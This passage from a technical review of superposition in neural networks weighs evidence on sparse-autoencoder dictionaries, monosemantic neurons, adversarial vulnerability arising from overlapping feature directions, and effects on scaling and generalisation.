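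Detection is a better test, but among thousands of random directions, some are likely to align partly with any given concept. Good detection scores therefore don't show that training has found the network's own directions. The explained variance is more encouraging, since it rose from 0.27 to 0.70 when the directions could move slightly, and rose further with full training. The learned directions fit the activations much better than arbitrary ones.

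A dictionary may not capture everything the network uses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) considered replacing the residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. He estimated that, with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that converting loss into equivalent computing power is hard to get right. Bushnaq's broader point was that a dictionary might miss half of the features, or even 90%, while raising the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

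Vompa's tests on Qwen3-4B showed that newer autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. The missing part could consist of features that the dictionary failed to learn, or of something that is not a sparse sum of directions. Only the first would fit the superposition account, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish them.

### Measured angles

Researchers usually have only estimates of a trained network's feature directions, so they can't directly measure the angles between them. Kozlowski and Boutyline's semantic axes overlapped far more than random directions do, but each axis may have combined several features. The angles between an autoencoder's latents also depend on how many latents it has, since a larger autoencoder can split "dog" into breeds with similar directions.

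In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) directly measured how closely feature maps align in small image classifiers. A feature map is the grid of values that one channel of the network produces. The researchers compared the maps on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (aligned). In a network built from MobileNetV3 blocks, most maps were close to perpendicular, with values between 0 and 0.5. Most maps in a ConvNeXt network were also close to perpendicular.

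Hollard and colleagues then trained versions of MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt with an extra activation function, SoLU, which amplifies strong values relative to weak ones and so should suppress interference. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in MobileNetV3 but by only about 1% in ConvNeXt. They conclude that MobileNetV3 relies on small amounts of interference and ConvNeXt does not.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurements. Two feature maps are similar if their channels respond in the same places, which depends on the images as well as the network. Each channel is its own axis, so comparing channels can't show that there are more features than dimensions. The drop in accuracy might have other causes, because SoLU changes more than interference.

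Small overlaps between feature directions would be weak evidence for superposition, because random directions in a wide layer also have small overlaps. Stronger evidence has to come from the number of features and how well the network recovers them.

### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the idea that neurons are usually mixtures of unrelated features. In many recent language models, an MLP neuron multiplies a gate by a second number that can be positive or negative, so the neuron can take large values of either sign. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and assesses them separately.

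Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

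The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether responding to similar idioms in two languages is one job or two. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

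A neuron can hold two features in superposition even when each of its poles has a single meaning. This happens when its positive values represent one feature and its negative values represent an unrelated one, as in the opposite pairs that were common in the toy models. A layer in which every pole had a single meaning could therefore represent up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

Cammarata also reinterprets one of the original examples of superposition. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later layers could read it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination, so the example lacks the recovery that superposition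 requires. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

More evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks had broader meanings, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

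This differs from the toy models, which saved space by combining features that rarely occurred together, whether or not they were related. A neuron for all cars also combines several features, but the network may no longer be able to tell them apart, in which case they are not in superposition. Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to gradual growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call these meanings unrelated. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, though, and its percentages depend on judgements about relatedness that others might make differently.

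### Testing what neurons do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study that Cammarata co-authored. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

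They then traced which earlier neurons caused these strong activations and which later ones used them, and grouped similar cases into "modes". This method compares computations rather than texts, so two dissimilar texts can belong to the same mode if they lead to the same computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were still polysemantic by this standard.

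AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, a model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though distinguishing it from closely related text is harder. In the range of strong activations, replacing the real activations with ones simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how sparse the neurons are. The 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons were ranked together, keeping 12% was enough to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

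The reply also reports tests on 23 open models. In larger models, the share of neurons needed for each token was smaller but the number was greater:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Both sets of numbers can be right. They measure how many neurons matter for each token, and a neuron can matter for many tokens and still have only one meaning. But interference depends on how many features are active together, so a falling percentage doesn't mean less interference.

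Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a linear map based on how small changes to activations affect the output, averaged over many positions in text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

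One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. It would look polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output has a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

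If a network computes in superposition, so that a neuron belongs to the codewords of several unrelated features, the neuron's output vector should contain a part for each feature, and the other neurons in each codeword should outweigh the unwanted parts. Neurons would then routinely add unrelated concepts together. The rate of 1% is good evidence against this for concepts that the lens can detect. However, a vector that added a little to each of a hundred concepts might look like noise through the lens, so the result depends on how much of each vector the lens can explain. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the average used to build the lens, and describe an improved version.

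The neurons' output vectors are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers steered models with these vectors about as well as with trained methods. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits of about 100 neurons can be enough to control a model's behaviour on a simple task.

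### Clean neurons and the residual stream

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. If most neurons in trained networks each represent one feature, that would suggest there is little superposition in the MLP layers, but superposition could still occur in the residual stream.

Clean neurons may even make overlap in the residual stream more likely. Pythia 6.9B has about 524,000 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron wrote a different concept to the stream, there would be 128 directions per dimension. Even if 99% of the neurons duplicated the others' concepts, more than 5,000 directions would remain, which is too many for all of them to be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions.

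This calculation doesn't prove that the stream is in superposition. The neurons' output vectors could be combinations of a smaller set of perpendicular features, like the million combinations of 20 features. Later layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote, leaving fewer directions in use at any one point. And the model must be able to recover the concepts it writes. Still, the neuron studies do not conflict with overlap in the stream.

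Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that both are true of typical language models. The residual stream stores extra features along almost perpendicular directions, and the MLP neurons do not. Linsefors limits this to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. There are four reasons:

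- Superposition in both places would create too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
- A method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The residual stream needs more compression than an MLP layer because the layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream also has to carry the results of every earlier layer.

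Correcting errors also takes many neurons in the known constructions. For a million features with ten active, the width that Hänni and colleagues give for error-corrected circuits is about a million neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no better than giving each feature its own neuron. This supports Linsefors's view but doesn't prove it, because training might find a solution that needs fewer neurons. The VPD result is also suggestive, but the number of components, like the number of latents, may partly reflect the method.

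One objection is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results partly answer this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store a fact in a combination of neurons that each have an ordinary meaning, much as it could represent a living female soccer player with three neurons. Many facts can share neurons this way without any neuron combining unrelated concepts.

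The compound words are still the main evidence against Linsefors's position. The neurons that responded to "social security" were in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition. The Pythia models are also older and mostly much smaller than those Cammarata and Tigges studied. The results may differ because larger, newer models have cleaner neurons, or because the 2023 experiments examined what activates a neuron and the 2026 ones mostly what it does. Applying the J-lens to the three "social security" neurons would help decide between these explanations. If each neuron adds something related to a single concept, their varied inputs may be less arbitrary than they look, but if each adds a mixture of unrelated phrases, at least some MLP layers compute in superposition.

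## Overlap and robustness

A network is robust if small changes to its input don't change its output much. The changes may be random, such as camera noise or blur, or they may come from an attacker. An adversarial perturbation is a small change designed to make a network fail without changing the correct answer. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest while keeping the total change below a limit.

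Networks that cope well with random noise can still fail under attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) collected photographs that a version of CLIP classified correctly until an attack changed their pixel values by at most 0.02. They kept only successful attacks, so accuracy on the attacked versions was zero. With random noise instead, accuracy was 98%. Overlapping feature directions are one possible reason for the difference.

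### How small changes add up

Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores a "dogs" feature and 10,000 others. With random directions, the typical overlap is 1/√400 = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of the other directions overlap the dogs direction by exactly 0.05 or −0.05. To read the dogs feature, the network takes the dot product of the layer's activation vector with the dogs direction, subtracts 0.3 and applies a ReLU.

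A text that doesn't mention dogs might have ten active features of strength 1. Their typical cross-talk is √10 × 0.05, or about 0.16, which the bias removes. The cross-talk exceeds the bias on only about 1% of such texts, and even if all ten overlaps were positive, the output would be just 0.2.

Now let an attacker change the feature strengths slightly. The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the text itself this is √10, or about 3.2, and the attacker may use 0.3, about a tenth as much. Ignoring the text's own cross-talk, three ways of using this budget give:

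| Change to the features | Effect on the dogs reading | Output for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise dogs by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Change each other feature by 0.003, with random signs | about 0.015 either way | 0 |
| Change each other feature by 0.003, with signs that match the overlaps | 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.05 = 1.5 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the network detects dogs at more than full strength, although no feature changed by more than 0.003. The attack makes thousands of features very weakly active, with their signs coordinated so that their overlaps with dogs add up. Ordinary inputs hardly ever have this pattern. They have a few strongly active features whose overlaps with dogs mostly cancel.

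Changing the feature strengths by a vector a shifts the reading of feature i by gᵢ · a, where gᵢ is column i of the Gram matrix. For a change of size r, the largest possible shift is r‖gᵢ‖, which occurs when a points along gᵢ. If all feature directions have length 1, this maximum equals r/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity. With d features spread evenly over m dimensions, each feature's capacity is m/d and the largest shift is r√(d/m).

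Without overlap, the largest shift would be r. In the example, overlap makes it about five times larger. Overlap magnifies the effect of random changes by the same factor, but that effect starts out about √d times smaller, or a hundred times smaller in the example. A layer can therefore have enough overlap to be easy to attack while random noise still does little harm.

The attacker in this example has a lot of freedom. If feature strengths can't be negative, only features with positive overlaps are useful, and the largest effect falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. Real attackers change pixels or words, and may not be able to adjust thousands of features separately that way. But in a deep network they have more than one layer to exploit. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where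 they can interfere with further features.

### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism in 2022 on their small networks that compress and rebuild sparse features. They allowed attacks to change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's size. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the output ReLUs were at zero about 99% of the time, so there was often no gradient to follow. This could make the networks look more robust than they were. The researchers instead used the weights to calculate the best attack on each output, then chose the one that did the most harm.

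Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. This fits the calculation above, where the largest squared shift is r²d/m. More training data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to extend this to real networks, but noted that superposition could explain several other facts about adversarial examples. Robust networks tend to be less accurate, perhaps because they have to store fewer features, and they tend to be easier to interpret. Attacks on one network often work on another, which could happen if both arrange their features similarly. But these facts are weak evidence for superposition, since other theories can also explain them.

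Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of different densities, with each feature active from 10% to 100% of the time. When they calculated attacks from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. The strength of such an attack depends almost directly on the overlaps, so a high correlation is not very surprising, but it confirms that biases and ReLUs don't remove the effect.

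They also used a gradient attack designed to raise the total reconstruction error, with a little added noise to avoid missing gradients. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped sharply where features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this dip. It may occur because the raw readings of the two features in a pair have opposite signs, so the ReLU sets at least one of them to zero and an attack can disturb only one of the two outputs. If so, vulnerability depends on how the overlaps are arranged as well as on their total.

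Changing the density also changes the test inputs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with sparse data look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs let a change through. If so, the experiment would understate the effect of superposition.

### Attacks on known class directions

An attack on a network that reconstructs a list of features can only increase its error, because the task has no discrete right or wrong answers. Stevinson and colleagues instead designed a small classification task. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A network compresses the input x to h = Ex, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and gives class c the score w_c · h. Because the input determines the correct class, the researchers could confirm that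 each attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer.

To make the network score class t above class s, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_t − w_s) · h. Changing the input by a changes this difference by (w_t − w_s) · Ea, or Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) · a. The best attack of a fixed size therefore points along Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). If the network encodes evidence for each class c along w_c, the same direction it uses to score that class, this attack changes the evidence for c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s).

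Evidence for an unrelated class can therefore be part of an attack. Suppose that class 1 has direction w₁ = (1, 0), class 2 has direction w₂ = (0, 1), and the attack aims to change the prediction from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1) is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has direction (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, and reducing the evidence for class 3 helps the attack more than any equal change to the evidence for class 1 or 2. The network fits three classes into two dimensions in both cases, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the best attack.

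In the trained networks, the attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, compared with about zero for random directions. This is good evidence that the formula describes real attacks, but not that overlap causes vulnerability, because the formula also holds for perpendicular feature directions. Shi and colleagues note that it gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, whether or not the network uses superposition.

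The evidence about causes comes from changing the amount of compression. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. A change could still alter the network's answer, but only by altering the correct answer too. With more classes per dimension, the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack fell steeply:

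| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Overlap and the number of classes both increase along a row, and more classes make the task harder. But the number of classes can't be the main reason accuracy under attack falls, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

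In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged. Because the number of dimensions was fixed, this result links the form of an attack to particular overlaps more directly than the other tests do.

### Why attacks transfer

The same experiments suggest why an attack on one network can work on another. Rotating all the directions in a layer leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks have the same best attacks if their arrangements differ only by a rotation, but generally not if they differ in other ways.

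Stevinson and colleagues varied how much the data constrained the arrangement by changing which classes tended to have evidence at the same time:

| Correlations in the data | Effect on the directions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | They varied from one training run to another | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | The two in a pair were perpendicular, but the rest varied | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a cycle occur together | Nearly the same arrangement every time | 98% |

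The average transfer rates come from 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. They fit the explanation very well, but these networks are so simple that they can differ in little besides the arrangement of their directions.

Image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different starting points also had similar overlaps between their class directions, with "cat" relatively close to "dog", for example. The pattern seemed to depend on which classes the networks confused. When the researchers started from a classifier pretrained on millions of other images, it classified the new images almost perfectly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run. If overlap in the final layer is the main reason attacks transfer between networks, they should transfer poorly between these pretrained classifiers, which would be worth testing.

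### Vision transformers

To test the mechanism in deeper networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to image patches. They placed a narrow layer just before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this layer had two to ten dimensions.

For each successful attack, they compared how much the change to the pixels raised or lowered each class's score with the change that the class directions predicted, w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out the original and target classes, which would match in any successful attack. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

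The average correlation between the lists was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Two other image datasets showed the same trend, as did a ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. The ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between about 94% and 97% at every width, so the trend is not just a side effect of narrow layers making the network worse.

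A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer. In the vision transformer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions accounting for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A common training technique can therefore increase overlap even in a layer with plenty of dimensions.

These correlations describe the form of attacks, and geometry alone may explain some of the increase. In two dimensions, a change that moves an activation vector toward the target class can vary in few other ways, so it tends to affect the remaining classes as predicted. In ten dimensions, the vector can also move in many directions that the prediction leaves out. A high correlation doesn't show that the network would have resisted the attack if its class directions had overlapped less.

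Accuracy under attack is a better test of that. Stevinson and colleagues measured it alongside accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of the same photographs with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects:

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
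| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Corruption reduced accuracy by nearly the same proportion at every width. The network kept about 87% of its normal accuracy with either two or ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack followed a different pattern, so reduced capacity alone doesn't explain vulnerability to attacks.

But the last column also weakens the case for overlap as the main explanation. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Giving every class its own dimension had made attacks impossible in the small synthetic networks but made almost no difference here, so most of the vulnerability must have another source. That source could still be superposition in earlier layers, where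 nobody knows the feature directions, or something unrelated.

### Noise in inputs and labels

Other evidence on random noise concerns polysemantic neurons rather than overlapping directions. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on three kinds of image-network features: ordinary features, sparse-autoencoder latents, and features from a training method that allows only non-negative values. Each sparse-autoencoder latent and each non-negative feature responded mostly to one kind of image.

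On 100 ImageNet classes, all three classifiers were 66–67% accurate when the training labels were correct. When 90% of the labels were noisy, accuracy fell to 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the autoencoder's latents and 48.1% with non-negative features. The cleaner features also did better when the test images contained random noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

These differences are large, but they are weak evidence about overlap, since neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. Both alternatives also make the features sparse, and sparsity alone may stop a classifier from fitting wrong labels. Finally, resistance to wrong labels is a property of the learning process, while an adversarial perturbation acts on a trained network.

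### What adversarial training removes

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Adversarial training does this by including attacked inputs in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tried it briefly and found that it reduced superposition. Eliminating superposition completely, however, took attacks 80% as large as the input, which they considered unreasonably large.

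Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks adversarially, on an equal mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At a given density, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In one comparison, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference of the ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are safer than others. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training has to limit it in the worst case.

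Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) proposes a more specific explanation, that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the space. The term "non-robust features" comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that classifiers rely partly on patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

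Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and labelled 30 features robust and 70 non-robust in advance. In the training data, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of robust features by 6 and non-robust features by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. A network with ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

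The match is perfect, but that is unsurprising given how Elimadi built the data. At a sparsity of 0.88, active non-robust features have a strength of about 0.19 and active robust ones about 5.6. The attacks have a size of about 1, a tenth of the average input's. An attack can change a non-robust feature by more than five times its strength, but a robust one by less than a fifth. Squared error also gives the strong features about 900 times as much weight, so dropping the weak ones adds very little error. The non-robust features in this experiment are simply weak, whereas those that Ilyas and colleagues described can be very useful to a classifier.

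The proposal also can't explain all of Elimadi's results. In an earlier experiment, every feature had the same range of strengths, so none was inherently less robust than another, yet adversarial training still made the network drop more of them. A simpler explanation that fits both experiments is that attacks make overlap more harmful, so the network stores fewer features and drops the least valuable ones first if they differ in value. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

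### Sparse-autoencoder error as a measure

The true features of a full-sized network are unknown, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis did this by measuring the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of latents allowed per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

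They argue that superposition should raise this error because the autoencoder then has more features to learn, and more of them are active at once. They could not think of another change that would lower the error. Shi and colleagues are more cautious because nobody has tested for such alternatives.

An autoencoder's error can fall without any change in overlap. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular features, 20 of them active at equal strength on each image, and an autoencoder has a latent for each feature but can use only eight at a time. It leaves out 12 of the 20 active features, or 60% of the squared activation. If adversarial training halves the number of active features to ten and all the features stay perpendicular, the autoencoder leaves out only two, or 20%. Lower error could therefore mean that the network represents simpler information, whether or not its features overlap less.

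Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents when ResNet18 was under attack. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that exploits overlap should activate many features weakly, so the PGD result gives some support to the idea that PGD exploits overlap. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images and might use more latents for any sufficiently unusual activation vector. Random changes that move the activations equally far would be a useful comparison.

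### When the feature count rises

Another measure gives a different answer about adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs, then define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

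Bereska and colleagues then trained classifiers of different sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. Adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features and sometimes reduced it:

- With only two classes, it rose to as much as twice its original value.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- Very small networks lost features even on easy tasks, while large single-layer ones gained them even with ten classes.
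- In ResNet-18 it fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in late ones.

The researchers think that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little has to give some up. The toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions would be short of capacity, which may be why they always lost features. The idea is plausible, but some results don't fit it. With three classes, for example, moderate adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

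The count is an imperfect measure of overlap because it rises whenever an autoencoder splits one feature into several latents. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the count only to compare networks under identical settings. Even then, adversarial training might change how an autoencoder splits features as well as how many features the network has.

The two ResNet-18 results could both be true. F depends on how evenly the network uses its features across all inputs, while reconstruction error depends heavily on how many features are active on one input. A network could use more features overall but fewer on each input, which would raise F and lower the error. The studies also used different images and attacks. Neither study measured overlap, so they don't show whether adversarial training reduces it in networks of this size.

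### Overlap as a cause

The synthetic classifiers are the best evidence that overlap can be sufficient for vulnerability. Their only important flaw was having too few dimensions, and attacks stopped working when they had enough dimensions. But not all overlap makes a network easy to attack. Opposite pairs were less vulnerable than the general trend suggests, and ten classes in five dimensions were almost as robust as five classes.

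A network can be vulnerable to small input changes without overlap, because the changes can add up across pixels. Suppose a network has a single feature and reads it from 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the reading by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, while the same changes with random signs shift it by only about 0.01. Stevinson and colleagues credit this kind of explanation to Goodfellow and others. They present superposition as an additional explanation and claim only that it is sufficient for such vulnerability.

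It is much less certain how often overlap is the main cause in practice. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is, but in their ResNet18 experiments they changed robustness and then looked for signs of superposition, which can't show how changing superposition would affect robustness. The vision transformer experiments come closer to testing that effect, and in them a large reduction in overlap at the final layer barely improved robustness.

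A better test would change the overlap inside a full-sized network while keeping its width, accuracy and training data the same. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying activation functions such as SoLU. In experiments by Hollard and colleagues, SoLU hardly reduced the accuracy of a ConvNeXt network, so the test might be feasible with that network.

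## Overlap and generalisation

Overlap can make networks easier to attack, but Pichat and colleagues write that superposition combined with partial quasi-orthogonality may improve both robustness and generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs outside its training data. They reason that one set of heavily trained neurons supports many aspects of language.

They cite *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual neurons respond to and the researchers scored the explanations. The paper's detailed list of contributions includes writing, scoring and revising explanations, and removing neurons to measure the effect, but no test of robustness or generalisation. The claim could still be true, but this source isn't evidence for it.

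In their survey of September 2026, Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation. Part of the difficulty is that a benefit could mean several things:

- lower loss at a given width
- faster training
- better performance on new data
- correct handling of new combinations of familiar features

The answer also depends on what overlap is compared with. A layer of fixed width can avoid overlap only by dropping features, whereas a wider layer can keep them all and make them perpendicular. Overlap could easily be better than dropping features but worse than using a wider layer.

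### Lower loss at a given width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared letting features overlap with dropping some of them, using a version of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues. The i-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to 1/iᵃ, so increasing a made rare features rarer. They controlled superposition through the training method. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop rare features, while a term that pulled the length of each feature's direction toward 1 made it keep nearly all of them.

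Suppose a network of width m keeps the m most common features without interference and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which falls roughly as 1/m^(a − 1) when a is above 1. With a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

If the network keeps every feature, the loss comes from their overlaps. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, and the number of features doesn't depend on the width, so doubling the width should halve the loss. The trained networks behaved this way for a wide range of frequency distributions. At the same width, networks with strong superposition also had a lower loss than networks with weak superposition.

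Overlap had a clear advantage over dropping features. But the researchers generated new data at every training step, so the experiment can't show whether overlap helps a network generalise from a limited dataset.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that converts the final activation vector into a score for every next token. The average squared overlap was again roughly 1/m. They also fitted each model's loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the width. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for the Chinchilla models.

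The overlap measurement shows that the heads spread their tokens out about as well as random directions do. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and for 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, even a perfect arrangement would be only about 8% lower. The measurement doesn't show that training found a special arrangement, or how the middle layers store the features they have learned.

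The fitted exponent is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. Wider language models are usually deeper too, and the parameter count of the Chinchilla models grew roughly as m^2.5. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss comes from processing in the transformer layers, and suggest that in well-proportioned models this part falls at a similar rate to the loss from overlap. If so, the fit can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of extra processing.

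They also propose that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. As possible support, they mention nGPT, an architecture that fixes the lengths of its vectors and trains faster. This evidence is only suggestive, because fixing the lengths of vectors doesn't determine the angles between them. A more direct test would compare language models of the same size with different amounts of overlap.

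### Faster training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that superposition can speed up the middle of training. In their experiments, a student network learned to copy a fixed teacher, which multiplied the strength of feature i by 1/iᵇ. The 1,024 features again had frequencies proportional to 1/iᵃ.

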